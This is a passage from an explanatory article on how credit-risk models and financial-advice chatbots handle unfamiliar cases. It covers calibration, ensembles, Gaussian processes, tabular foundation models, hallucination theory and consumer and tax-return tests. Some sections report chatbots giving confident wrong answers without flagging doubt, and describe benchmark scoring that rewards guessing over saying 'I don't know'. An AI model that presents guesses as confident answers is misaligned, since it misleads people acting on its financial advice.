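3. If the classes have different weights, their rates differ for almost any x, and the highest score pulls ahead of the others without limit.
4. The network converts scores into probabilities by dividing e^score for each class by the total for all classes. The probability of the leading class therefore tends to 1.

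A lending model has only two classes, default and repayment, so the difference between their scores is the log-odds of default. In the outermost region, the log-odds are a linear function of α, as in applicant A's logistic regression.

But the network may be less predictable than the regression, because a few cases near the edge of the data can determine the slope of the last segment. Suppose the network also gives log-odds of −4.6 at 120,000, but a couple of defaults among the highest earners have given the last segment an upward slope of 0.04 per thousand. At 300,000 the log-odds are then 2.6 and A's PD is 93 percent. A slightly different sample might have produced a downward slope and a PD near zero.

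The theorem requires that no region give two classes identical weights, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Its other limits matter more to a lender. It assumes that inputs can grow without bound, which is reasonable for income but not for age. It scales all the inputs together, whereas A is unusual only in her income. It doesn't establish how far from the data the network becomes very confident, which could be at twice the highest recorded income or at a thousand times. It also doesn't cover gaps between familiar cases, such as the one B falls into.

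Adjusting the model's output afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a popular correction for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant. Dividing by 2 would change A's log-odds from −10 to −5, but they would still fall without limit as her income rose. Rejecting the model's low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, as Hein and colleagues point out, because its predictions on these unfamiliar inputs have high confidence.

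They contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training cases. Far from all the cases, the bumps shrink towards zero, so every class gets about the same probability. That is sensible for image recognition, but with two classes it means a PD of 50 percent, and an automated lender with any normal cut-off would refuse every unfamiliar applicant. Lenders need a measure of unfamiliarity separate from the PD, so that they can treat unfamiliar applicants differently from high-risk ones.

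### The limits of calibration tests

A calibration test can't expose such errors if the test set contains no incomes above 120,000, because the model's predictions above that level don't affect the result. A lender could change A's PD from 0.005 to 60 percent and every calibration figure would stay the same. Setting aside a random tenth of past loans for testing doesn't help, because the sample has the same gaps as the data it comes from.

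A handful of relevant cases hardly improves matters. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which Meijerink and colleagues compute by sorting N predictions into K bands, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent:

ECE = (1/N) × sum over bands of Nₖ × |average prediction − observed rate|

Here Nₖ is the number of cases in band k. Suppose 10,000 test loans are perfectly calibrated, and 8,000 of them are in the lowest band, which has a default rate of 4 percent. The lender adds 20 unusual borrowers with a predicted PD of 1 percent, and 4 of them default. The model is badly wrong about this group, but the ECE rises from zero to only about 0.04 percentage points.

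Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a band, which Meijerink and colleagues give as a reason why the measure reveals little about individual predictions. Recalibration can similarly leave individual errors uncorrected. If a lender finds more defaults overall than the model predicted and adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds, the portfolio's average may become correct, but A's PD only rises from 0.0045 to 0.0075 percent.

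### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

For a lender, aleatoric uncertainty is about whether an applicant will default, and epistemic uncertainty is about whether her PD is right. Meijerink and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about a model's parameters, such as the slope of the income line, and uncertainty about its structure, such as whether the line is straight. A's confidence interval of 0.001 to 0.019 percent reflected only uncertainty about the parameters.

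Disagreement between models that fit the data about equally well, which can help to monitor batches of new cases, is also a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty for a single applicant. If the models' PDs for her are p₁, p₂ and so on, with average p̄, the total variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first part on the right estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. The following example uses five models and two applicants.

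| | Applicant C | Applicant D |
|---|---|---|
| PDs from the five models | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11% | 1, 2, 5, 12, 30% |
| Average PD | 10% | 10% |
| Total variance | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.08996 | 0.0785 |
| Epistemic part | 0.00004 | 0.0115 |

The models agree about C and disagree widely about D, although their average predictions are identical. Many studies use entropy instead of variance, and it can be split in a similar way. But the entropy of the average prediction measures only total uncertainty, so it would be the same for C and D. It is highest at a probability of 50 percent. In a portfolio where almost every PD is below that, a lender that referred the cases with the highest entropy to a person would be referring its riskiest applicants, whether or not they were unfamiliar.

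### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

A deep ensemble is the simplest way to get several models. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the standard method, which trains the same network on the same data several times with different random seeds and averages the predictions. The seeds change the network's starting weights and the order of the training cases. A bootstrapped ensemble also trains each member on a different random sample of the data.

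Disagreement between the members is useful evidence that the data don't settle a prediction, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they do. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that disagreement in a deep ensemble comes from random starting points. The members still share the same structure, inputs and past cases. If the lender approved applicants with short histories only when they were unusually good, all the members learn that short histories are safe. If the lender uses trees that all stop splitting at around 110,000, they all give A roughly the same PD.

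Even when ensemble members disagree, the usual measure of disagreement can fail to detect it. Suppose a lender fits two logistic regressions to different samples of its loans. Their predictions agree at the average income of 60,000, but their slopes are −0.027 and −0.033.

| | Applicant on 50,000 | Applicant A on 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PD from the first model | 7.4% | 0.009% |
| PD from the second model | 7.8% | 0.002% |
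| Gap in percentage points | 0.4 | 0.007 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.06 | 1.44 |

The two models' predictions differ by far fewer percentage points for A than for an ordinary applicant, so an alarm based on this gap would treat A as one of the clearest cases. In log-odds, however, the gap for A is 24 times as large as the gap for the ordinary applicant. A lender that uses an ensemble should therefore check the log-odds too, although both models still assume a straight line and neither allows for a PD of 1 percent.

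Bayesian neural networks replace each fixed weight with a range of plausible values. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data, and update it with the training cases to get a posterior. The prediction averages over the posterior:

P(default | x, data) = average of P(default | x, weights) over the posterior

The exact calculation is usually impossible, so researchers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction, perhaps 100 times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time. Bayes-by-Backprop learns a mean and a spread for every weight. Both methods use the spread of the resulting predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

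Far from the training data, the network's answer depends mostly on the prior and the network's structure, because there are no nearby cases to correct them. A Bayesian version of A's regression would average over many slopes but still include only straight lines.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts the prior on the prediction curve itself. A function called a kernel specifies how closely the curve's values at two inputs should be related. In a common form, with income as the only input, it is proportional to

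exp(−(difference in income / length scale)²)

With a length scale of 20,000, the correlation between the log-odds at incomes of 120,000 and 300,000 is practically zero. Data on borrowers earning 120,000 therefore don't affect the estimate for A, and the process returns to its prior. If the prior for the log-odds has a mean corresponding to a PD of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5, A's PD could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3 and 50 percent. This range is far more useful than an estimate of 0.005 percent because it shows that the lender doesn't know A's PD.

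With a length scale of 400,000, however, the relation is 0.82, so the process treats A as fairly similar to the borrowers on 120,000. The software normally chooses the length scale that best fits the data, and it may well choose a long one if risk changes smoothly between 20,000 and 120,000. The width of the answer for A would then depend on assuming that the smooth pattern continues.

Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, give an example of how such assumptions can fail. They scored 95 percent prediction intervals by adding the average width to a penalty for outcomes that fell outside. On an engineering problem with 40 training cases and four inputs, some of them categorical, the Gaussian process's intervals had an average width of only 0.044 but a penalty of 1.523, so it was badly overconfident. On a smoother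 problem with 400 training cases, the width was 0.026 and the penalty 0.007. They used default settings throughout and didn't deliberately test unfamiliar inputs.

The other obstacle is training time. For a basic Gaussian process, it grows with the cube of the number of cases, so training on ten times as many loans takes about a thousand times as long. Faster approximations exist, but the basic method doesn't suit a lender with several hundred thousand loans.

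### Tests on hospital and bank data

Two studies from 2020 tested whether these methods recognise unfamiliar people in tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a lender's. Both used intensive care records to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Meijerink and colleagues removed one group of patients from the training data, such as emergency admissions or people with a particular disease, and checked whether the model was more uncertain about that group than about familiar patients. They measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar patient gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one.

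For most groups, the ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout had an AUC close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Uncertainty was even lower for patients with planned admissions than for familiar patients. This may have been appropriate, because the model predicted deaths in that group very well without having trained on it. The model performed worse on emergency admissions, and its uncertainty was also higher for them, so Meijerink and colleagues concluded that ensembles might warn of unfamiliar groups where a warning matters most.

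Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, got less reassuring results when they tested more methods on the same hospital's data and on 38,072 stays at other American hospitals. The models were barely better than guessing at recognising emergency admissions as unfamiliar. They also predicted deaths in that group significantly worse, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general. The only group the methods recognised well was newborns, who differed from the other patients on the most inputs.

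Both teams also multiplied one input at a time by a large factor, as a faulty sensor or a typing error might. Most methods became more certain. In the tests by Ulmer and colleagues, which used factors from 10 to 10,000, the AUC fell well below 0.5, so uncertainty was a worse guide than random guessing. They explain that a classifier divides the space of inputs into open-ended regions and stays confident far beyond its training data. Averaging several classifiers widens the uncertain strip between regions but is unlikely to remove the problem.

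Meijerink and colleagues relied on the entropy of the average prediction, which might explain part of the failure. But most methods still failed when Ulmer and colleagues also used the standard deviation between predictions and a measure of only epistemic uncertainty.

Anchored ensembles and Bayes-by-Backprop did better on the corrupted inputs. Anchored ensembles pull each member towards a different random set of weights, which makes the members disagree more. Bayes-by-Backprop had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.63 for predicting deaths, so its uncertainty probably reflected a poor fit. Neither method was consistently good at recognising the patient groups. The comparison leaves out Gaussian processes because they didn't scale to the full dataset and gave no useful results on smaller samples.

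Meijerink and colleagues repeated the corruption test on data about bank customers, with 13 inputs and 6,000 training cases. The ensembles again became more certain about corrupted records, and an ensemble of logistic regressions did extremely badly, which is consistent with the calculation for A. The models predicted whether customers would leave the bank rather than whether they would repay a loan, but this makes little difference to how they extrapolate. A range check would catch a misplaced zero, but not an applicant like B. Detectors that measure how closely an input resembles the training data also had mixed results on the patient groups.

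### Tabular foundation models

Since these studies, researchers have developed a different kind of model for tabular data, a single large network trained in advance on a huge number of mostly artificial datasets. A lender gives the network its past loans and new applications, and the network returns PDs without further training. TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known families.

These models seem promising for epistemic uncertainty because they approximate a Bayesian calculation. During training, each artificial dataset comes from a randomly chosen rule that relates inputs to outcomes. The network learns to average over all the rules that could have produced the cases it sees, giving more weight to the more likely ones. But for a yes-or-no outcome, the result is a single probability, and a PD of 1 percent can come from rules that all agree on that figure or from rules that differ widely. *TabCUQ*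 (2026) therefore argues that users need a separate estimate of uncertainty, particularly with small and medium-sized datasets.

The artificial training data are also limited because the past cases and the new ones always come from the same rule and the same population, as *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) points out. The network therefore never practises on a population that has changed. Even so, *TabPFN* (2025), a paper that explains the model to statisticians, found that the network can sometimes beat specialised methods under covariate shift.

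The newest models do very well on ordinary credit data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 had the best average AUC, 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree method. But TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. Logistic regression was almost exactly right on average, and CatBoost overestimated the rate by 1.27 points. A lender can correct such a bias with recalibration, as Baesens and colleagues suggest, at least for the kinds of borrower it has data on.

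Their main comparison doesn't show how the models treat unfamiliar applicants, because they split each dataset at random and so drew the test cases from the same population as the training cases. They also clipped extreme test values to limits calculated from the training data. If the upper limit for income were 118,000, every model would receive 118,000 as A's income. Clipping is a sensible precaution for a lender, but it prevents the comparison from measuring how the models extrapolate.

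De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *High Performance, Low Reliability*, examined how well such models express uncertainty on 112 datasets. They replaced each probability with a set of possible outcomes, chosen to contain the real outcome about 90 percent of the time. They then grouped cases by set size and recorded how often the sets contained the real outcome in the worst group. A low figure can mean that the model is often wrong when the set contains only one outcome.

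| | AUC | Lowest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models, 112 datasets | 0.874–0.890 | 0.494–0.517 |
| Boosted trees, 112 datasets | 0.862–0.864 | 0.532–0.544 |
| Foundation models, 20 noisy artificial datasets | 0.924 | 0.614 |
| Boosted trees, 20 noisy artificial datasets | 0.889 | 0.840 |

The foundation models ranked cases better but had lower success rates. On the 112 datasets, the difference is small compared with the variation between datasets, and only the artificial data show a large gap. The measure may also penalise accuracy, because a model that is right more than 90 percent of the time can reach the target while giving some cases an empty set, which never contains the outcome. The published formula doesn't exclude such sets. The study is a reason to check a foundation model's probabilities, but De Melo Costa and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work.

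In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested models on shifted data, including applications for credit secured on a home. The models drew on 2,220 past cases from one population, and their AUC on new cases from that population was between 0.70 and 0.74. Their AUC was generally lower on 6,914 cases from a population with a different default rate. Across the study's three datasets, the drops in AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060.

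The familiar test set for home credit had only 278 cases, so chance alone could move its AUC by about 0.03. The results show that foundation models are not immune to distribution shift, but they don't establish how much worse the models get on credit data. Loza and colleagues also measured only ranking, not calibration.

Nguyen and colleagues propose an alarm for foundation models that warns when new cases differ from past ones. They retrain the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on a batch of new cases while staying right about a set of past cases with known outcomes. Doing both is harder when the new cases resemble the past ones. When they don't, it is easier, and the method raises an alarm.

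The alarm worked well on most of the harmful shifts in 14 datasets, but not on the two financial datasets. A shift in a credit-default dataset lowered accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points, which Nguyen and colleagues classed as harmless. Their alarm still went off every time with TabPFN and 24 percent of the time with TabICL. Nine of the 15 other alarms they tested went off at least 99 percent of the time. The results were even worse on data from a bank's marketing campaign. A lender might disagree that a 2.8-point loss is harmless, and yes-or-no accuracy doesn't show whether the PDs were still correct. The method also tests cases in batches of 128, so a lender can't use it to find out whether A or B is the unfamiliar one.

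### The missing tests on loans

Some financial studies estimate the uncertainty of a model's predictions. *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence* (2022) uses an ensemble of neural networks in credit scoring to judge how volatile each prediction is, because lenders train their models only on approved applicants. Dhiman (2023), in *UQ for Credit Risk Management*, uses a method that estimates its own uncertainty. The study covers simulated and peer-to-peer loans, and it predicts how much a lender loses after a default rather than whether a default will happen.

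None of the studies in this section removed a recognisable type of borrower from a loan dataset and then measured both the error in the PDs and the change in the model's uncertainty. The best evidence that ensembles fail to flag unfamiliar people therefore comes from hospitals. The mathematical reasons apply equally to loans, so lenders should expect similar failures, but this evidence doesn't show how often they occur or how much they cost.

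A large lender could run such a test on its existing records. It would remove, for example, all borrowers with high incomes and short histories, train the model on the rest, and compare the model's PDs for the removed group with the group's actual default rate. It would then check whether the model's uncertainty was higher for this group than for familiar borrowers with the same PD. Without matching on PD, a measure such as entropy could be higher for the group just because its members look risky. The test would need a few hundred completed loans from the group, so it can't cover the rarest applicants or types of borrower to whom the lender has never lent.

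## Language models and unusual financial questions

A lender can test its credit model on borrowers it held back from the training data, but nobody outside the companies that built ChatGPT and Gemini can hold back part of the data used to train those chatbots. The chatbots run on language models, which learn to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books and other documents. Someone who asks one about a pension or a tax bill can't check whether that collection contained anything about their situation.

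It is hard to establish that a question is out-of-distribution. New wording is weak evidence, because the exact wording is nearly always new and thousands of web pages may answer the same question in other words. It is more useful to ask how rare the rule or the combination of facts is. A rule is probably rare in the training text if it applies to few people, belongs to a small country or changed recently. Combinations become rare quickly as the number of facts grows. If each of five independent characteristics applies to one taxpayer in ten, all five apply to only one in 100,000.

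### An example with income from two countries

Suppose a woman lives and works in one country and rents out a flat in another for 10,000 a year. Her home country taxes her worldwide income at 30 percent, so its tax on the rent is 3,000. The other country has already taken 20 percent of the rent, or 2,000, and her home country subtracts that from her bill, leaving 1,000. If she asks a chatbot how much tax she owes at home on the rent, it may apply the rule for flats in the owner's own country and answer 3,000.

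A language model can wrongly apply a domestic rule to a user's rent from a foreign flat for several reasons. The user may have written only that she receives 10,000 in rent, in which case the answer fits what she wrote and the mistake was not asking where the flat is. Or she may have mentioned that the flat is abroad, and the model applied the domestic rule anyway because most text about rental income describes people with ties to only one country.

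The model may also have learned nothing about a rule if very few documents mention it. Suppose a little-known clause in a treaty between the two countries says that only the country where the flat is located may tax the rent. She then owes her home country nothing, and even a careful answer of 1,000 is wrong.

Retrieval and calculation tools can help. A retrieval tool searches the web or a document collection and adds what it finds to the prompt. A calculation tool, such as a tax program, works out the amounts with ordinary code.

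| Cause of the error | Does retrieval help? | Does a calculation tool help? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot doesn't ask where the flat is | No | Only if the tool requires the location |
| It applies the domestic rule to a foreign flat | Only if the search covers foreign property | Yes, if the tool includes the exception and receives the right facts |
| It lacks the treaty rule | Yes, if the search finds the current treaty | Only if someone has programmed the treaty |
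| It subtracts wrongly | No | Yes |

Some systems supply the law directly instead of searching for it. One set-up in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) includes every section of the relevant statutes in the prompt, along with the facts of the case. The model doesn't have to recall the rules, but it must still pick the right one and calculate correctly.

Retrieval also depends on finding the right passage. A test of language models at the University of St. Gallen used 2,878 questions about 480 company annual reports that the models had not trained on. The models were good at interpreting information but poor at searching for it. Someone asking about an annual report at least knows which document to search, whereas the woman with the flat may not know that a treaty exists.

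### Facts that appear only once in training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a statistical explanation of why a model fills such a gap with a plausible falsehood, which they call a hallucination. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Their proof concerns the base model, meaning the model after its initial training on text and before any further training in answering questions. It works roughly as follows:

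1. A base model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so it can double as a truth test. The test labels a statement true if its probability exceeds a certain threshold, and false otherwise.
2. For some kinds of fact, the training text offers no pattern that separates true statements from false ones it doesn't contain. The truth test will then often be wrong.
3. The model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the error rate of this test, minus correction terms that are often small.

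The researchers' main example is birthdays, which can't be inferred from anything else about a person. For such facts, they derive a bound from the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. The idea, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that the number of facts seen only once indicates how many the data missed. If an adviser has logged 1,000 client questions, and 200 of them came up exactly once, there is roughly a 20 percent chance that the next question will be new to her.

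With probability of at least 99 percent, the bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of examples with a fact that appears only once, m is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the base model is. For birthdays, m is 364, so if s is 20 percent, N is a billion and δ is zero, the base model must err at least 19 percent of the time. For yes-or-no questions, m is 1, which makes the right-hand side negative and the bound useless. The researchers treat multiple-choice questions separately.

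The theorem covers facts with no pattern, but many tax rules have one, so applying it to financial advice takes some care. Countries often give credit for foreign tax in similar ways, so a model might correctly infer a rule it has never seen. The exact size of an annual allowance is much more arbitrary, like a birthday. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, describes a relaxed version of an earlier bound that allows some unseen statements to be more likely to be true than others, up to a fixed factor.

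Companies train base models further to turn them into chatbots. This training can reduce hallucinations but also worsen calibration. In data from OpenAI that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this stage and less so afterwards. The bound therefore doesn't predict how often a finished chatbot will be wrong. It also doesn't make errors inevitable, because a model can avoid false statements by answering "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact.

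Published financial rules may not be as rare as the birthday example suggests. Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced the argument about facts seen only once in training data in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They point out that the titles of published articles probably appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason a model must invent them, while the notes of a public meeting may contain facts that no other document mentions. Similarly, the main rate of income tax probably appears in many documents, but the terms of a small company's closed pension scheme may appear in only one.

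A model can also give wrong answers about a rule that is common in its training text if the rule has changed. When a government raises a tax rate, years of web pages with the old rate remain online, and at first only a few contain the new one. The theorem doesn't cover this problem because it assumes error-free training data. It also doesn't directly cover the case of the woman with the flat if the model has learned both the domestic rule and the foreign tax credit but fails to combine them.

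### Why common tests reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to encourage this, because most popular tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

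They propose telling the model in advance to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 80 percent, a wrong answer costs four points.

One chatbot might answer all 100 questions in a pension test, getting 66 right and 34 wrong, while another declines 30 and gets 60 right and 10 wrong. The usual scoring puts the first chatbot ahead, 66 points to 60. The proposed scoring deducts four points for each wrong answer, so the first gets −70 and the second gets 20, which better reflects what happens to people who act on the answers.

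The incentive is real, but Kalai and colleagues don't train a model under the new scoring to see how much its behaviour would change. A company that sells advice could adopt the scoring for its own tests without waiting for the rest of the field. It would also have to check that the model doesn't decline every unusual question, because that would leave people with rare circumstances without help.

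### Chatbots and British money questions

Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 questions about money, health, law, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools in September 2025. Experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Overall marks, which aren't shares of correct answers, ranged from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for Perplexity, with ChatGPT on 64 percent.

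One question deliberately misstated the annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000 and asked how to invest it. Which? reported that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the limit, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. The false premise was enough to cause the failure, which rarity in the training data can't explain because the real allowance is one of the best-documented numbers in British personal finance.

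In 2026, Which?'s *Can AI answer your money questions?* tested free versions of five tools on 15 personal finance questions. Gemini scored 67 percent for accuracy, Copilot 66, Google's AI Overviews 61, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 58 each. Perplexity had ranked first the year before but tied for last overall in 2026. The questions, criteria and products had all changed between the two tests, so a single ranking is weak evidence of a tool's quality.

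Several of the errors resemble those in the example of the foreign flat. When the researchers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning Britain, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave information that didn't suit a British customer. ChatGPT and Gemini gave 60 to 180 days as the period of medical history that insurers check, whereas British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. ChatGPT also cited American websites. Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT recommended a pension service that no longer exists.

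The tools did better at asking for missing facts, at least when the need was obvious. When the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools asked for the user's salary, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity also asked about the deposit. Everyone who applies for a mortgage has to give these two numbers, so this doesn't show that a chatbot would ask about a foreign flat.

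Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own testing with web search enabled had produced different results. These points don't explain the outdated tax rates, but they are good reasons not to treat 58 percent as ChatGPT's general accuracy.

A larger test found more failures, partly because it used a stricter standard. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 models on 121 questions about British pensions, tax, debt and savings. Saturn sells AI tools to financial advisers, so it benefits if general chatbots look unreliable. According to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*, an experienced paraplanner, who prepares reports for financial advisers, asked every model each question five times in July 2026. An answer passed only if it included every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would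 consider essential.

By this standard, the 17 current models were right 43 percent of the time on average. Free models scored 37 percent and paid ones about 51 percent. Accuracy was 54 percent on simple questions and 12 percent on complicated ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, failed 39 percent of the time, according to CNews' *ИИ врет вам всегда* (2026), a Russian trade-press article on the study.

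A failed answer in this test may be mostly right. Suppose a model has an 87 percent chance of including each essential item, independently of the others. It will pass 43 percent of the time when an answer needs six items and 12 percent of the time when an answer needs fifteen. The strict standard makes sense for a pension transfer, where one missing warning can be expensive, but the 57 percent failure rate doesn't mean that more than half of the answers were false.

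Some were plainly false, though. One chatbot told someone with ties to two countries that student loan repayments would stop if the borrower left Britain permanently, a rule that doesn't exist. CNews reports that another error, by the free model Claude Haiku 4.5, could have cost a pension saver £17,500 in extra tax. A third answer recommended first repaying the debts with the highest interest rates, which is fine for someone whose only debts are credit cards, but it didn't mention the more serious consequences of unpaid rent or council tax.

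### Wrong answers without a warning

None of these figures measures the share of wrong answers that showed no sign of doubt. Mint reports that the models in Saturn's test rarely flagged uncertainty and that their wrong answers sounded like right ones, but it gives no rate. A standard reminder to consult a professional can't help anyone tell the 3,000 from the 1,000 if it appears under every answer about tax.

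Telling a language model to answer only when it is sure doesn't reliably stop it from guessing. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

In that case, repeating the question would have exposed the problem. Research that Kalai and colleagues cite detects hallucinations by looking for inconsistent answers to related questions. This method works best when the model has no strong basis for any particular answer. But the woman with the flat might ask five times and get 3,000 every time, because the domestic rule dominates the training text. Agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence that they are correct, like agreement between credit models that have learned from the same past borrowers.

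A tester could measure confident errors by asking the model for a probability with each answer and checking calibration separately for common and rare questions. As with credit models, good overall calibration can hide confident errors on rare cases.

### Tax returns as a stricter test

Tax returns suit this kind of research because every line has a right answer. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested four models from Google and Anthropic on calculating American tax returns for 2024 and compared the results with those of a conventional tax program. A return counted as correct only if every checked line matched exactly. The best of these models, all now more than a year old, got about 32 percent of the returns right.

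Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested much newer models on TaxCalcBench returns for the 2025 tax year. The models calculated each return directly from the taxpayer's details and the tax instructions, first without web search and then with it. In a separate test, the models turned the tax forms into code that calculated the returns. The last column of the table shows the results after the models corrected their code using other sample returns.

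| Model | Direct answer | With web search | Code, first attempt | Code after debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

The columns may not be strictly comparable. Han and colleagues describe a set of 51 returns, but the percentages fit 50 returns for the first two columns and 40 for the others. With so few returns, the eight points that Claude Fable 5.1 gained from web search could also be due to chance.

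The other two models' gains from web search are too large to dismiss, but both models still got about a third of the returns wrong. GPT-6 got 17 returns wrong with web search, though in six of them every line was within $5 of the right amount.

Long calculations are part of the difficulty. When GPT-6 answered directly, it got 83 percent of individual lines right but only 38 percent of whole tax returns. Some lines depend on a chain of up to 30 earlier steps. If each step is right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent and never cancel out, a chain of 30 is right 74 percent of the time. Doing the calculations in code removes the arithmetic slips, and anyone can inspect the code.

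But a mistake in the code affects everyone the faulty line applies to. In a test on 2024 returns, the older model GPT-5.5 wrote a program with a wrong refund formula. Every return with a refund came out wrong, and only 35 percent of the returns were correct. That error is easy to notice because refunds are common, but a wrong formula for widowed taxpayers could go unnoticed for years.

The test returns also missed some of the tax code's branches, which are the paths a program can take, such as the calculation for people above an income limit. The sample returns used to correct the 2025 code exercised about 93 percent of the lines on the forms but only 44 percent of the branches. The final test covered 73 percent of the branches, so GPT-6's perfect score provides no evidence about the other 27 percent, where rare exceptions are likely to be.

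Han and colleagues also tried to prove mathematically, for 50 randomly chosen lines, that the code from Claude Opus 5.5 always gave the same result as a reference program. They succeeded for 43 lines and found inputs that produced different results for the other seven. The model's code was wrong in six of those cases. The reference program was wrong in one, where it gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 when the tax instructions specify $200,000. A test built from typical returns would probably have missed that error.

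### What broad knowledge can add

A lender's credit model learns only from the lender's own past borrowers and a fixed list of inputs, while a language model has learned from text about many countries and professions. That broader training could help the language model with a case unlike any the lender has seen.

General financial knowledge is no longer the main weakness of language models. Washington Square News (2025) reports that 23 models passed a mock version of the third and highest level of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, which includes essay questions. The exam has a published syllabus and plenty of study material, so training text presumably covers its content well. PLANADVISER's *Popular AI Chatbots Struggle With Estate Planning, but Pass CFA Exams* contrasts such results with free chatbots' misleading answers to customers' questions about estate planning. A company that sells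 estate-planning software ran the estate-planning test.

The FCA's *Money Talks* (2025), a research note from Britain's financial regulator, found that language models seem to simplify financial concepts accurately. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, which found that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving and investment patterns that standard economic models recommend. But Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* notes that the advice often fails to adjust properly to shocks such as unemployment. A model can therefore give someone good advice for most of their working life but poor advice in the year they most need it. King's College London recommends testing each model on individual clients and not just by its average recommendations.

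A large general model can outperform a smaller one trained for a specific field. *SteuerLLM* (2026) tested models on German tax-law exams. Its own 28-billion-parameter model, trained specifically on German tax law, earned 28 percent of the points. Most general open models scored below 25 percent, but DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model, scored higher than the specialist. All of these models are well behind the latest ones, so the scores are little evidence of what chatbots can do now.

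A language model could be useful in a limited way for Applicant B, the engineer who has just moved to the country. It might read a foreign bank statement, explain what a foreign credit score means, and point out that fifteen years of payments don't appear in her local file. A conventional model with no input for foreign records can't do any of this.

Estimating her PD requires knowing how often people like her default, which a language model can't learn by understanding her documents. If no lender has recorded that rate, no text will contain it. The model would probably still produce a figure if asked, and a PD of 4 percent would look as authoritative from a chatbot as from a scorecard.

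None of these studies compares a language model with a credit model on types of borrowers that are rare in the credit model's training data. A lender that holds back such a group to test its credit model could also ask a language model to estimate their probabilities of default, using unpublished loan records. LendingClub's loans, which many studies use, have been public for years, so a language model may have learned some of their outcomes during training.

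## Methods for detecting out-of-distribution applications

A lender can't reliably tell from a predicted probability of default or a chatbot's answer whether a case is unfamiliar, so it needs a separate check, called a detector, that compares each application with past ones. Most detectors score how unfamiliar each application is, and the lender looks more closely at those that score above a threshold.

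The lender should compare new applications with past loans whose outcomes it knows, not with all past applications. If it has refused 500 people like Applicant B, the engineer who has just moved to the country, a detector built on all applications will classify her application as familiar, even though the lender doesn't know how often such people repay.

### Range and eligibility rules

The simplest detector records the lowest and highest value of each input among past borrowers and flags any application with a value outside those limits. It can also flag a category that has never occurred, such as a new type of work visa. Eligibility rules have a similar effect. For example, a lender that built its model on salaried employees might not use it for the self-employed.

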